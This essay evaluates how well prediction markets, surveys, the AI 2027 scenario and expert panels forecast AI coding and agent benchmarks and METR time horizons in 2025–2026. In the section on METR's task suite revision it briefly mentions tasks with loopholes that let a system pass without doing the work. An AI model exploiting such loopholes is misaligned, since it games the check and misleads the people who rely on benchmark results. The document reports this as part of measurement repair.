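The three sets of prices from February 2025 allow a fair comparison because all date from about ten and a half months before the deadline. On average, traders gave the winning bracket 21%, slightly more than the 17% it would have had under equal odds. By autumn, Manifold's traders were much more accurate on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the year's models were already out.

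Traders showed no consistent bias towards expecting too much or too little progress. If the probability within each bracket is spread evenly, the February outcome percentiles are about 33 for SWE-bench Verified, 34 for RE-Bench and 52 for Cybench. These suggest that traders expected slightly too much progress, but luck could easily explain so small a lean. In the time-horizon market they expected too little, and the outcome percentile was about 90 or higher. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra, and one trader called 6 to 8 hours the obvious bet on current trends. Within weeks, METR had measured a model at roughly twice that.

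One possible reason for the contrast is that SWE-bench Verified has a maximum score, and its faulty problems keep scores below even that. A time horizon has no maximum, so a sudden advance shows up in full. Four outcomes are too few to test this explanation.

### Thin trading

A market price is a good forecast only if people who know better have a reason to correct it. By February 2025, six traders had exchanged about 64 tokens in the market on RE-Bench. In the market on SWE-bench Verified, 15 traders had exchanged about 314, and one of them complained that it was possible to bet only pennies.

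With so little money involved, one or two traders can change the forecast a lot. When two traders had entered the RE-Bench market, its prices implied a 40% chance of a score below 1.0. After two more entered, the prices implied a 61% chance of a score above 1.2. News about the benchmark is unlikely to explain the shift, since Epoch AI records that o3 raised the best known score only from 0.60 to 0.61. The new forecast was also less accurate, with a ranked probability score of 0.55 instead of 0.44 (lower is better).

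Thin markets can even give logically inconsistent probabilities. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* at one point gave a 97% chance to a score of at least 60% and a 95% chance to one of at least 50%. Any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%, so the higher threshold cannot be the more likely one. A trader could have made a certain profit by betting on the lower threshold and against the higher one, but the gain would have been about 2%, with the money tied up for years, so traders had little reason to do it.

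Manifold labels the markets behind the February prices "resolved", but it had no results when it closed them. It was shutting down its cash-prize markets, so it paid traders according to the current prices and let the play-money versions continue. Anyone who collects old markets automatically could mistake these for ten-month-old forecasts settled by actual results.

More money in a market doesn't guarantee a more useful question. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* lists a real-money market with $4.4 million in trades across 18 companies. About a quarter of the trading was on whether Alibaba would win, and Alibaba's price ended at zero. The market ranked companies against each other by their coding average on the LiveBench leaderboard, with ties broken alphabetically, so even a perfect forecast of the winner would not show how well AI could code.

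### Prices that follow the judge

Traders earn money by predicting how a market will be resolved, which may differ from what the technology does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives a political example, a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. The rules also covered cases where he was prevented from fulfilling his duties, so in principle there could have been a dispute if he had been stuck in an elevator for half an hour.

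The time-horizon market resolved on METR's estimates. On 20 February 2026, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). The price of the 8-to-16-hour bracket, which was 13% in January, rose to 92%. One trader explained buying it by noting that METR's range of uncertainty extended to 98 hours but the rules counted only the central estimate. The 92% was therefore a forecast of METR's published number, not of the model's true horizon.

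By early March, METR had lowered its estimate to about 12 hours, which did not change the winning bracket. An equally large upward revision would have raised the estimate to 17 hours, and the 92% bet would have lost even though the model had not changed.

On many Manifold questions, the person who wrote the question also decides how it resolves. In *By what factor will the cost for SotA SWE-agents drop*, traders forecast how much cheaper it would become to match the mid-2024 record on an easier version of SWE-bench. The question's creator revised the baseline on 31 August 2025, and the market resolved the next day to a 50- to 250-fold drop. Traders' final prices gave that bracket 31% and an even larger drop 37%. The log score is −1.17, compared with −1.61 for equal odds, but some of the error may be due to the rule change.

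The creator of Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* had even more discretion. The question was whether AI would take less than a year to go from succeeding at most 15-to-60-minute tasks to succeeding at most tasks of one to four hours. The creator promised to accept evidence from smaller groups if more than 90% confident in it. Seven people had traded on the question when the creator resolved it "yes".

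The last price before a market resolves mostly measures how clear the resolution had become. Two Manifold markets had prices recorded after their deadlines, which therefore don't show what traders foresaw. In *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, Anthropic stood at 95% when the market resolved in its favour, a month after the deadline. In *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, the winning bracket stood at 83% more than two weeks after the deadline.

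Prices also leave out the chance that a question will never be resolved. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* carried a warning that it might be annulled if METR changed its tests too much. Traders get their money back if a market is annulled, so they can ignore that possibility when they choose a bracket. One trader on that market quoted an informal poll in which METR staff gave, on average, only about a 60% chance that a similar question for the end of 2026 would have an unambiguous answer.

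Markets with several thresholds can also be partly resolved. In January 2026, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 92% chance to a horizon of more than 10 hours and a 5% chance to one of more than 50 hours. The 10-hour threshold could resolve "yes" as soon as METR published its February estimate, but the 50-hour threshold cannot resolve "no" before 31 December, so the traders can't be scored fairly until then.

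## How accurate were forecasts of agent performance for 2025?

Between five and ten people answered each Metaculus question on 2025 benchmark scores. The AI Digest survey received 345 to 380 answers to each of its benchmark questions, so no single respondent could change a median much.

The table compares forecasts on the survey's four coding and agent questions with the results Epoch AI reports. A positive error means respondents expected slower progress than occurred. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecast implied.

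| Benchmark | Score at opening | Median forecast | Result | Error | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.35 |

The median respondent underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld, overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified and was almost exactly right on RE-Bench. Compared with a forecast of no change, the median forecasts had skill scores between 0.57 (Cybench) and 0.94 (RE-Bench). That baseline was easy to beat in 2025, but these were still good forecasts for a year in which the best OSWorld score nearly tripled.

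The success of the RE-Bench forecast is uncertain, partly because the question covered all seven tasks, while the result of 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Its seven-task average would be 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two tasks, or 1.09 if it had matched the human experts on both. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast was too low.

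Cybench has a similar gap. Cotra notes in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task, and the median forecast would have been far too low either way.

Two of the survey's yes/no questions also concerned agents. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report at least "Medium" risk for model autonomy and a 60% chance that it would do so for cybersecurity. Both questions had resolved "yes" by April 2025, so the median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.16.

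### The ranges

A little over a third of the people who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. The result fell inside 87.0% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified, 86.6% for RE-Bench, 85.8% for OSWorld and 70.0% for Cybench. Across all four benchmarks, 83% of the 552 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that calibrated forecasters would average over many questions.

Those 552 intervals cover only four outcomes, though, and one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the figure noticeably. People who give a range may also be more careful than those who don't. Epoch AI doesn't say whether it recalculated the OSWorld share after raising that result from 66.3%.

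The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but most forecasters who gave a range had allowed for a score as low as 80.9%.

### Why Cybench came out low and SWE-bench Verified high

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench miss, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and said that the benchmark looked hard. Many also expected labs to withhold high scores, because a system that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This was reasonable to consider, since the question could count only reported scores, but Anthropic published the score that settled it.

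The survey contributed to the error by listing the best Cybench score so far as 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but AI Digest learned of this only later. The median forecast was 27 points above the listed score. Adding 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. This is only a rough guide to how much the outdated figure mattered, because respondents didn't all reason by adding points.

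On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score may have misled respondents in the opposite direction. After o3 was announced, they could see its score of 71.7%, which didn't count under the survey's one-attempt rule. The best score AI Digest counted was 62%, from December 2024. The median forecast was 16 points above o3's score. Adding the same 16 points to 62% gives 78%, which is less than three points from the result.

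This can't be the whole explanation, because early respondents started from 55%. Some later ones did too, since the survey's reference figures were several weeks out of date before anyone changed them. Respondents who forecast high scores gave other reasons:

- Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed well suited to coding tasks.
- Labs were competing on this benchmark in particular. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model.
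- Scores on a benchmark tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range, and this one was already in the middle.

Epoch AI considers all of these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. It doubts that faulty problems were the cause, because separate analyses found errors in only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI also ran many models on the benchmark, and between them they solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore implied that a single system would do slightly better than all of those models combined, which in hindsight was a lot to expect, even with a ceiling above 90%.

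Respondents disagreed about OSWorld for a more technical reason. The optimists saw it as an engineering problem that could be solved with enough effort. The pessimists thought it required understanding images well, which language models couldn't do. But a system can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, for example by typing commands. This made the pessimists' argument weaker than it seemed, though Epoch AI thinks few people knew it at the time.

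On RE-Bench, people who forecast 1.2 or more expected labs to train for this kind of task because such tasks give a system quick feedback on each attempt. Those who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave no real reason, and one called their answer a naive guess. Those in between relied more on the past rate of improvement but disagreed about what that rate was. The median forecast was very close to the reported result, but judging by their explanations, respondents don't appear to have shared a reliable method.

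### What the o3 announcement changed

o3's effect on forecasts is clearest for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it raised the best score most. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the final result of 40.7% before the o3 announcement, and about 10 points above it afterwards. The combined median of 40% looks nearly perfect because it mixes forecasts that were much too low with others that were somewhat too high. The combined medians for coding may hide similar differences, although o3 changed the known scores less on those benchmarks.

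The announcement also gave later respondents an advantage on the leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 ranked respondents answered after the announcement, and they took 14 of the top 16 places. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, answered before it and ranked 41st overall but 8th among the 138 early respondents.

Cotra was an exception, finishing third with answers from 13 December, about a week before the announcement. In the review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so a forecaster can evidently err mostly in one direction and still outrank almost everyone else.

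### Short and long timelines

People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, but they were not more accurate. Their average score on the survey's benchmark questions, where higher is better, was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected a later date. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI found that the difference between the two groups' averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

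The errors in the first table help explain this. A respondent who raised every forecast by ten points would have done better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench Verified. With only a handful of questions and errors in both directions, it is hard to distinguish optimists from pessimists by their scores, however many people respond.

The two groups may not disagree much about benchmarks. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are weak evidence that AI can replace a worker. Epoch AI says this is largely what divides Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades.

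Survey respondents who expected human-level AI later than the median date of 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as other respondents. The AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for 2030, but the same reasoning would support the later date too.

Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues also ranked high, Jonas Vollmer in 10th place and Thomas Larsen in 16th. All three did particularly well on Cybench, where most people expected too little progress. Relative to other respondents, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. They had expected more progress on those benchmarks than occurred.

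### The dated predictions in *AI 2027*

Their scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), leaned the same way. Its first chapter is called "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", and the chapter's footnotes contain two predictions of agents' benchmark scores, 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38% on OSWorld, and a typical skilled person scored about 70%.

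*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) recorded best scores of 45.2% and about 75% as of mid-July. Lifland replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, admitted that the scenario never made this clear, and doubted that the extra weeks would change the conclusion. They didn't change it for SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Futures Project gives the best score by that deadline as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

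The group's prediction of 85% was plausible at the time. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models with one attempt per problem. They rose from 33.4% in June 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025, or about 3.6 points a month. Extending that line to the end of August gives 84%. Sonnet 4 was close to the line in May, at 72.7%, but progress then slowed. The group made much the same mistake as anyone who had extended the line, by assuming that models would solve the last problems as quickly as the earlier ones.

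On the OSWorld benchmark, the scenario forecast a score of 65% by August, and the survey's median forecast was 60% by December. The best score by the end of December was 72.6%, though on a revised version of the test. The survey therefore underestimated progress, while the scenario overestimated it, since agents passed 65% up to four months late.

Most of the scenario's claims about agents were qualitative, and the AI Futures Project judges most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. The scenario predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants and that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and usage stayed low. Coding agents did begin to work more independently, but not especially through the chat program Slack, as the scenario had suggested they would. The scenario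 also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project now thinks the lead was two months at most.

These verdicts deserve less weight than the numbers because the writers graded their own prose. Some claims were also easy to get right. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* describes a public tracker that gave the scenario "100% accuracy" on claims that were obvious, very general or already true in April. The project itself concedes that one passage it marked as correct described the world as it already was at publication.

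### The pace multiplier

To combine its numerical predictions, the AI Futures Project converts each into a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality kept pace with the scenario, 0.5 that it moved half as fast and 2 that it moved twice as fast. In its simplest form,

pace multiplier = actual gain ÷ predicted gain over the same period.

The scenario predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, so the multiplier is 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19. For something that grows exponentially, such as computing power, it makes more sense to count doublings. If a scenario predicts a fourfold increase and the quantity only doubles, one of the two predicted doublings has occurred and the multiplier is 0.5. These illustrative calculations may differ in detail from those in the project's spreadsheet.

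Using results up to the end of 2025, the project concluded that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, until the end of 2027.

The last column of the first table applies the same multiplier to the AI Digest survey. The four values average about 1.2, so benchmarks rose somewhat faster than the median respondent expected. The average is above 1 because of Cybench and OSWorld, and the scenario made no prediction for Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey's and the scenario's forecasts were both too fast. The average therefore doesn't show that the survey's forecasts were more cautious than the scenario's on every benchmark.

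### Which baseline, and which curve?

A multiplier depends on the starting score. Commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* pointed out that the best SWE-bench Verified score in April 2025 was either about 65%, based on the public leaderboard, or 70.3%, counting a version of Claude that made several attempts in parallel and picked one. The table shows how the same prediction of 85% scores from each starting point.

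| Start | End | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (the project's figure) | 74.5% | 13 | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| 65% (leaderboard) | 74.5% | 20 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| 70.3% (several attempts) | 80.2% (several attempts) | 14.7 | 9.9 | 0.67 |

The project probably started from o3's score, which OpenAI had measured with several attempts, but its end point allowed only one. Of the possible combinations, this makes progress look slowest. Using the same kind of score at both ends puts progress at 0.48 to 0.67 of the scenario's pace, rather than a fifth. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted in every version of the calculation.

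A benchmark's maximum score also limits how far ahead of schedule progress can be. If the starting score is 72% and the target is 85%, a perfect score would give a multiplier of 2.2. If faulty problems make 90% the practical maximum, the limit is 1.4. Computing power has no such limit, so a year of very fast growth could give it a multiplier of 3 or 4. An average across both kinds of measure therefore includes some forecasts that could never have turned out far too slow.

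The multiplier for METR's time horizon depends on which curve is used as the prediction. The AI Futures Project published a graph of the 80% time horizon alongside the scenario, but the curve contained an error. The actual horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same April 2025 model. The project says its newer model would have given a value in between.

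The two multipliers imply very different predictions. If the horizon had doubled three times during the period, a number chosen only for illustration, a multiplier of 1.04 would mean that the scenario had predicted about a sevenfold increase, and a multiplier of 0.66 would mean about a 23-fold increase.

The forecast should be scored on the published curve, because that is what readers saw and could have acted on. By that standard, the writers predicted faster progress than occurred. The corrected curve helps test whether the group's model was any good, and the evidence so far is favourable. But the model could produce many paths, and the project chose for its comparison a central one among those in which AI overtakes human programmers in March 2027. The comparison would be more convincing if the group had named that path in advance.

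### The research speedup

The hardest prediction to grade was how much AI would speed up AI research. The scenario has AI making a company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project judged that progress was behind this pace at the end of 2025, but mainly because it had revised its estimate of the starting level.

The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. After seeing the trial, the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. In a reply to readers, the group called the resulting grade "arguably" unfairly harsh.

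For example, suppose the scenario starts at a speedup of 1.3 and predicts 1.5 by the end of the year. The group later decides that the speedup actually started at 1.1 and rose to 1.3. The predicted and actual gains are both 0.2, so progress was exactly on pace. But measured from the original starting level of 1.3, there was no progress, so the multiplier is zero.

Both numbers are informative. The zero correctly shows that AI was less useful to researchers at the end of the year than it was in the scenario. But it is unsuitable for stretching the remaining timeline, because it would imply that the next step never comes. It is probably best to report the error in the starting level separately from the error in the rate of change.

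In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which now puts reality five months ahead of the scenario rather than behind it. The 1.7 isn't directly comparable with the scenario's 1.9, because it measures the overall pace of AI progress rather than software research alone.

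Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own later model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's range is wide and its 80% is a guess, so "five months ahead" is a rough figure. Still, the change is big enough that the end-of-2025 grade looks like a poor guide to where this quantity was heading.

### How the average was taken

The figure of 65% also depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its predictions. Its category averages give between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

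The item average looks better largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power (data centres and chips), which was mostly on pace. A mean of 75% over 15 predictions is a total of 11.25. If the seven computing predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged (11.25 − 7) ÷ 8, or about 0.53.

The project prefers the category average because it focuses more on what AI systems can do than on how much hardware they use. That reason is fair, and even stronger for anyone interested in agents. But the category average gives a category with one badly measured quantity as much weight as one with seven well-measured quantities, which is how the research speedup lowered the result.

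The choice of averaging method changes the projected date for full automation of coding by nearly a year. The scenario's original date, the start of 2027, moves to about May 2027 at 84% of the predicted pace and to about April 2028 at 58%.

Averaging ratios causes another problem, whichever grouping is used. If one quantity moves twice as fast as predicted and another half as fast, their mean multiplier is 1.25, which suggests that progress is faster than predicted. But the first takes half the predicted time and the second takes double, so the mean time taken is also 1.25 times the prediction, which suggests that progress is slower. A geometric mean gives 1 in both cases, but it fails when any multiplier is zero, as on a benchmark where nobody improves the record.

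The measured pace also depends on which predictions are graded. When the project graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026, it put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but had dropped several predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing a lagging prediction raises the average even if AI progress hasn't sped up, so the two grades alone don't show that it accelerated.

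### Did the writers expect their own scenario?

A multiplier below 1 means that progress was slower than the scenario described, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the writers were surprised. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year tends to come before the median because long delays are possible.

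In July 2025 Lifland put the team's medians at roughly 2028 to 2033, in the comments on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*. Suppose the scenario reaches a milestone in June 2027, 26 months after publication, and a writer's median for it is June 2028, 12 months later. That median implies a pace of 26 ÷ 38, or 68% of the scenario's. A median of June 2033 implies 27%. The measured pace of 65% is therefore near the fast end of what the writers expected, and several of them should have been surprised by how fast progress was. The calculation is crude because the scenario speeds up over time, so its first nine months may be a poor guide to the rest.

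The same caution applies to using the early misses to redate the whole scenario. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* supposed that the two benchmark targets might take six months instead of three, and noted that doubling the entire timeline would put self-improving AI in 2029. Its author called this highly speculative, and Lifland thought that so few data points could support only a slight shift. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025, but by the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

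### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

Neither group resembles AI researchers at large. The survey's respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task about 17 years sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey did. Epoch AI thinks the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Only five people wrote the scenario.

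Comparing respondents with short and long timelines doesn't solve this. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even most of the long-timeline group expected them sooner than the typical researcher did. The survey therefore can't show how well a real sceptic would have forecast SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld.

A wider comparison suggests that other groups did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most in forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's period includes most of 2026, when progress was faster, so the ranking may not hold for 2025 alone. But it fits the survey's results on Cybench and OSWorld, where even people who expected rapid progress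 underestimated it.

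## How are forecasts for 2026 and later faring?

Most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, but the time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low.

On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and Cotra calculated that at this pace the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Because growth might recently have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

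The answer depends mostly on how much growth had sped up. The table extends METR's trends from Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, to the end of 2026. METR was using task suite 1.0 when Cotra made the forecast, and introduced the larger suite 1.1 about two weeks later.

| Models since | Doubling time, suite 1.0 | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
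| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 197 days | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 124 hours |

METR didn't remeasure models from before 2023, so the first row hardly differs between the suites. Cotra's median is close to the suite 1.0 trend since 2023. The trend since 2024 already gave 62 hours, well above Cotra's 80th percentile, but it was based on only two years of models.

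### Why Cotra changed the forecast

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the slowest doubling time in the table, a 12-hour horizon in early February would grow to about 38 hours by the end of December. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours would be right only if growth slowed to one doubling in eleven months.

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval was so wide, so she also looked at individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months, although the specifications were unusually precise. Cotra's new guess was that horizons on tasks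 like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could build tasks long enough to measure them.

By late November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks a working week long, which falls between the two forecasts. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, the record was already at Cotra's 80th percentile. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the record would reach about 52 hours in another six weeks, roughly twice the January median and half of 100 hours.

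So the January median was probably too low, but a result somewhat above the 80th percentile would be no great surprise.

The final figure also depends on which models METR tests. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, so the result for a model released in December may not appear until January.

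### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 covered METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecasts for the horizon at the end of 2026 and for the year it will reach eight hours. The table adds the doubling times that these forecasts imply, assuming the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

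| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 2028 | 1.3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | 2037 | 7.4 years |

All three groups expected growth in 2026 to be slower than METR's long-run trend, a doubling about every 196 days, and much slower than the trend since 2023. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

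The answers about eight-hour tasks are harder to defend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter doublings, yet the experts' median forecasts place the two more than three years apart. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert held both views. Respondents may also have named a delay that merely sounded reasonable, as Alexander suspected happened in the AI Impacts surveys.

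Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected less AI progress than experts, and the institute found the same tendency in earlier waves of the panel when the two groups disagreed. The superforecasters' eight-hour forecast is the better of the two so far, but this one answer doesn't show that they have become more bullish in general.

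By November the year-end medians were almost certainly too low. In the spring, the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. METR finds that the two kinds of horizon grow at very similar rates. If the ratio has held, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is above all three medians but short of eight hours. Extended from the Mythos result, METR's trend since 2023 would reach eight hours in November 2026, and its trend since 2019 would do so in January 2027. Unless progress slows sharply, even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 will be too late.

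### Five problems out of fifteen

LEAP forecasters had underestimated progress in coding before. In a survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%, which exceeded the 2026 forecast and matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

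The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section then had only 15 problems. The four best systems had each solved one, and three between them. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by about three.

With only 15 problems, luck can affect the score. If they are a random sample of similar problems, a system that solves five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the experts' forecast for 2026, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole error. The benchmark's problems are also replaced regularly, and later sets may be harder. The institute nonetheless says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, because the best score counts.

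A quarter of the panel's superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030. That forecast has not yet resolved.

### Which forecasts AI has overtaken

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Inferred" marks the estimate based on the ratio between the two horizons.

| Forecast | Median | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Overtaken, if the new tasks count |
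| LEAP public: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Overtaken |
| LEAP experts: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | About 5 hours (inferred) | Very probably overtaken |
| LEAP superforecasters: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | About 5 hours (inferred) | Very probably overtaken |
| LEAP: 80% horizon of eight hours | 2028 to 2037 | About 5 hours (inferred) | Open, probably too late |
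| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% | Overtaken |
| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% | Reached |

Every forecast settled so far was too low. But a best score can never fall, so before the deadline a forecast can be proven wrong only if it was too low.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 will be a fairer test once the year is over, because it includes everyone's answers, not just those AI has already overtaken. According to the AI Futures Project, which worked on the survey, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do their work. Benchmark scores and uplift are the parts relevant to coding and agents. The survey closed on 25 January, before Opus 4.6 came out, so no respondent had seen the result that made Cotra revise her forecast.

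### How METR's measure changed

Suite 1.0 had 170 tasks. For suite 1.1, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a system pass without doing the work. METR also switched its testing software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

These repairs were sensible, but they changed past results. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes on suite 1.0 to 214 minutes on suite 1.1. Suppose forecasters had been asked in early 2025 whether any model would reach a three-hour horizon by the end of that August, when GPT-5 came out. A forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09 on suite 1.0, where the answer is no, and 0.49 on suite 1.1, where the answer is yes.

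The revision lowered the estimates for older models, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4 and from 5.4 to 3.5 for another. It also raised the estimates for newer models, and together these changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forecast of a 165-day doubling time was therefore exactly right on the first suite but too slow on the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

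GPT-4's horizon is an unreliable starting point for measuring growth. Fithian re-estimated the horizons in October 2026 and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it fits a straight line even across this range, where difficulty is nearly flat. Fithian used a flexible curve instead, and it predicted successes and failures on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

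The correction matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the re-estimate barely affects forecasts about 2026. It could, however, change the score of a forecast about how far horizons had risen since GPT-4.

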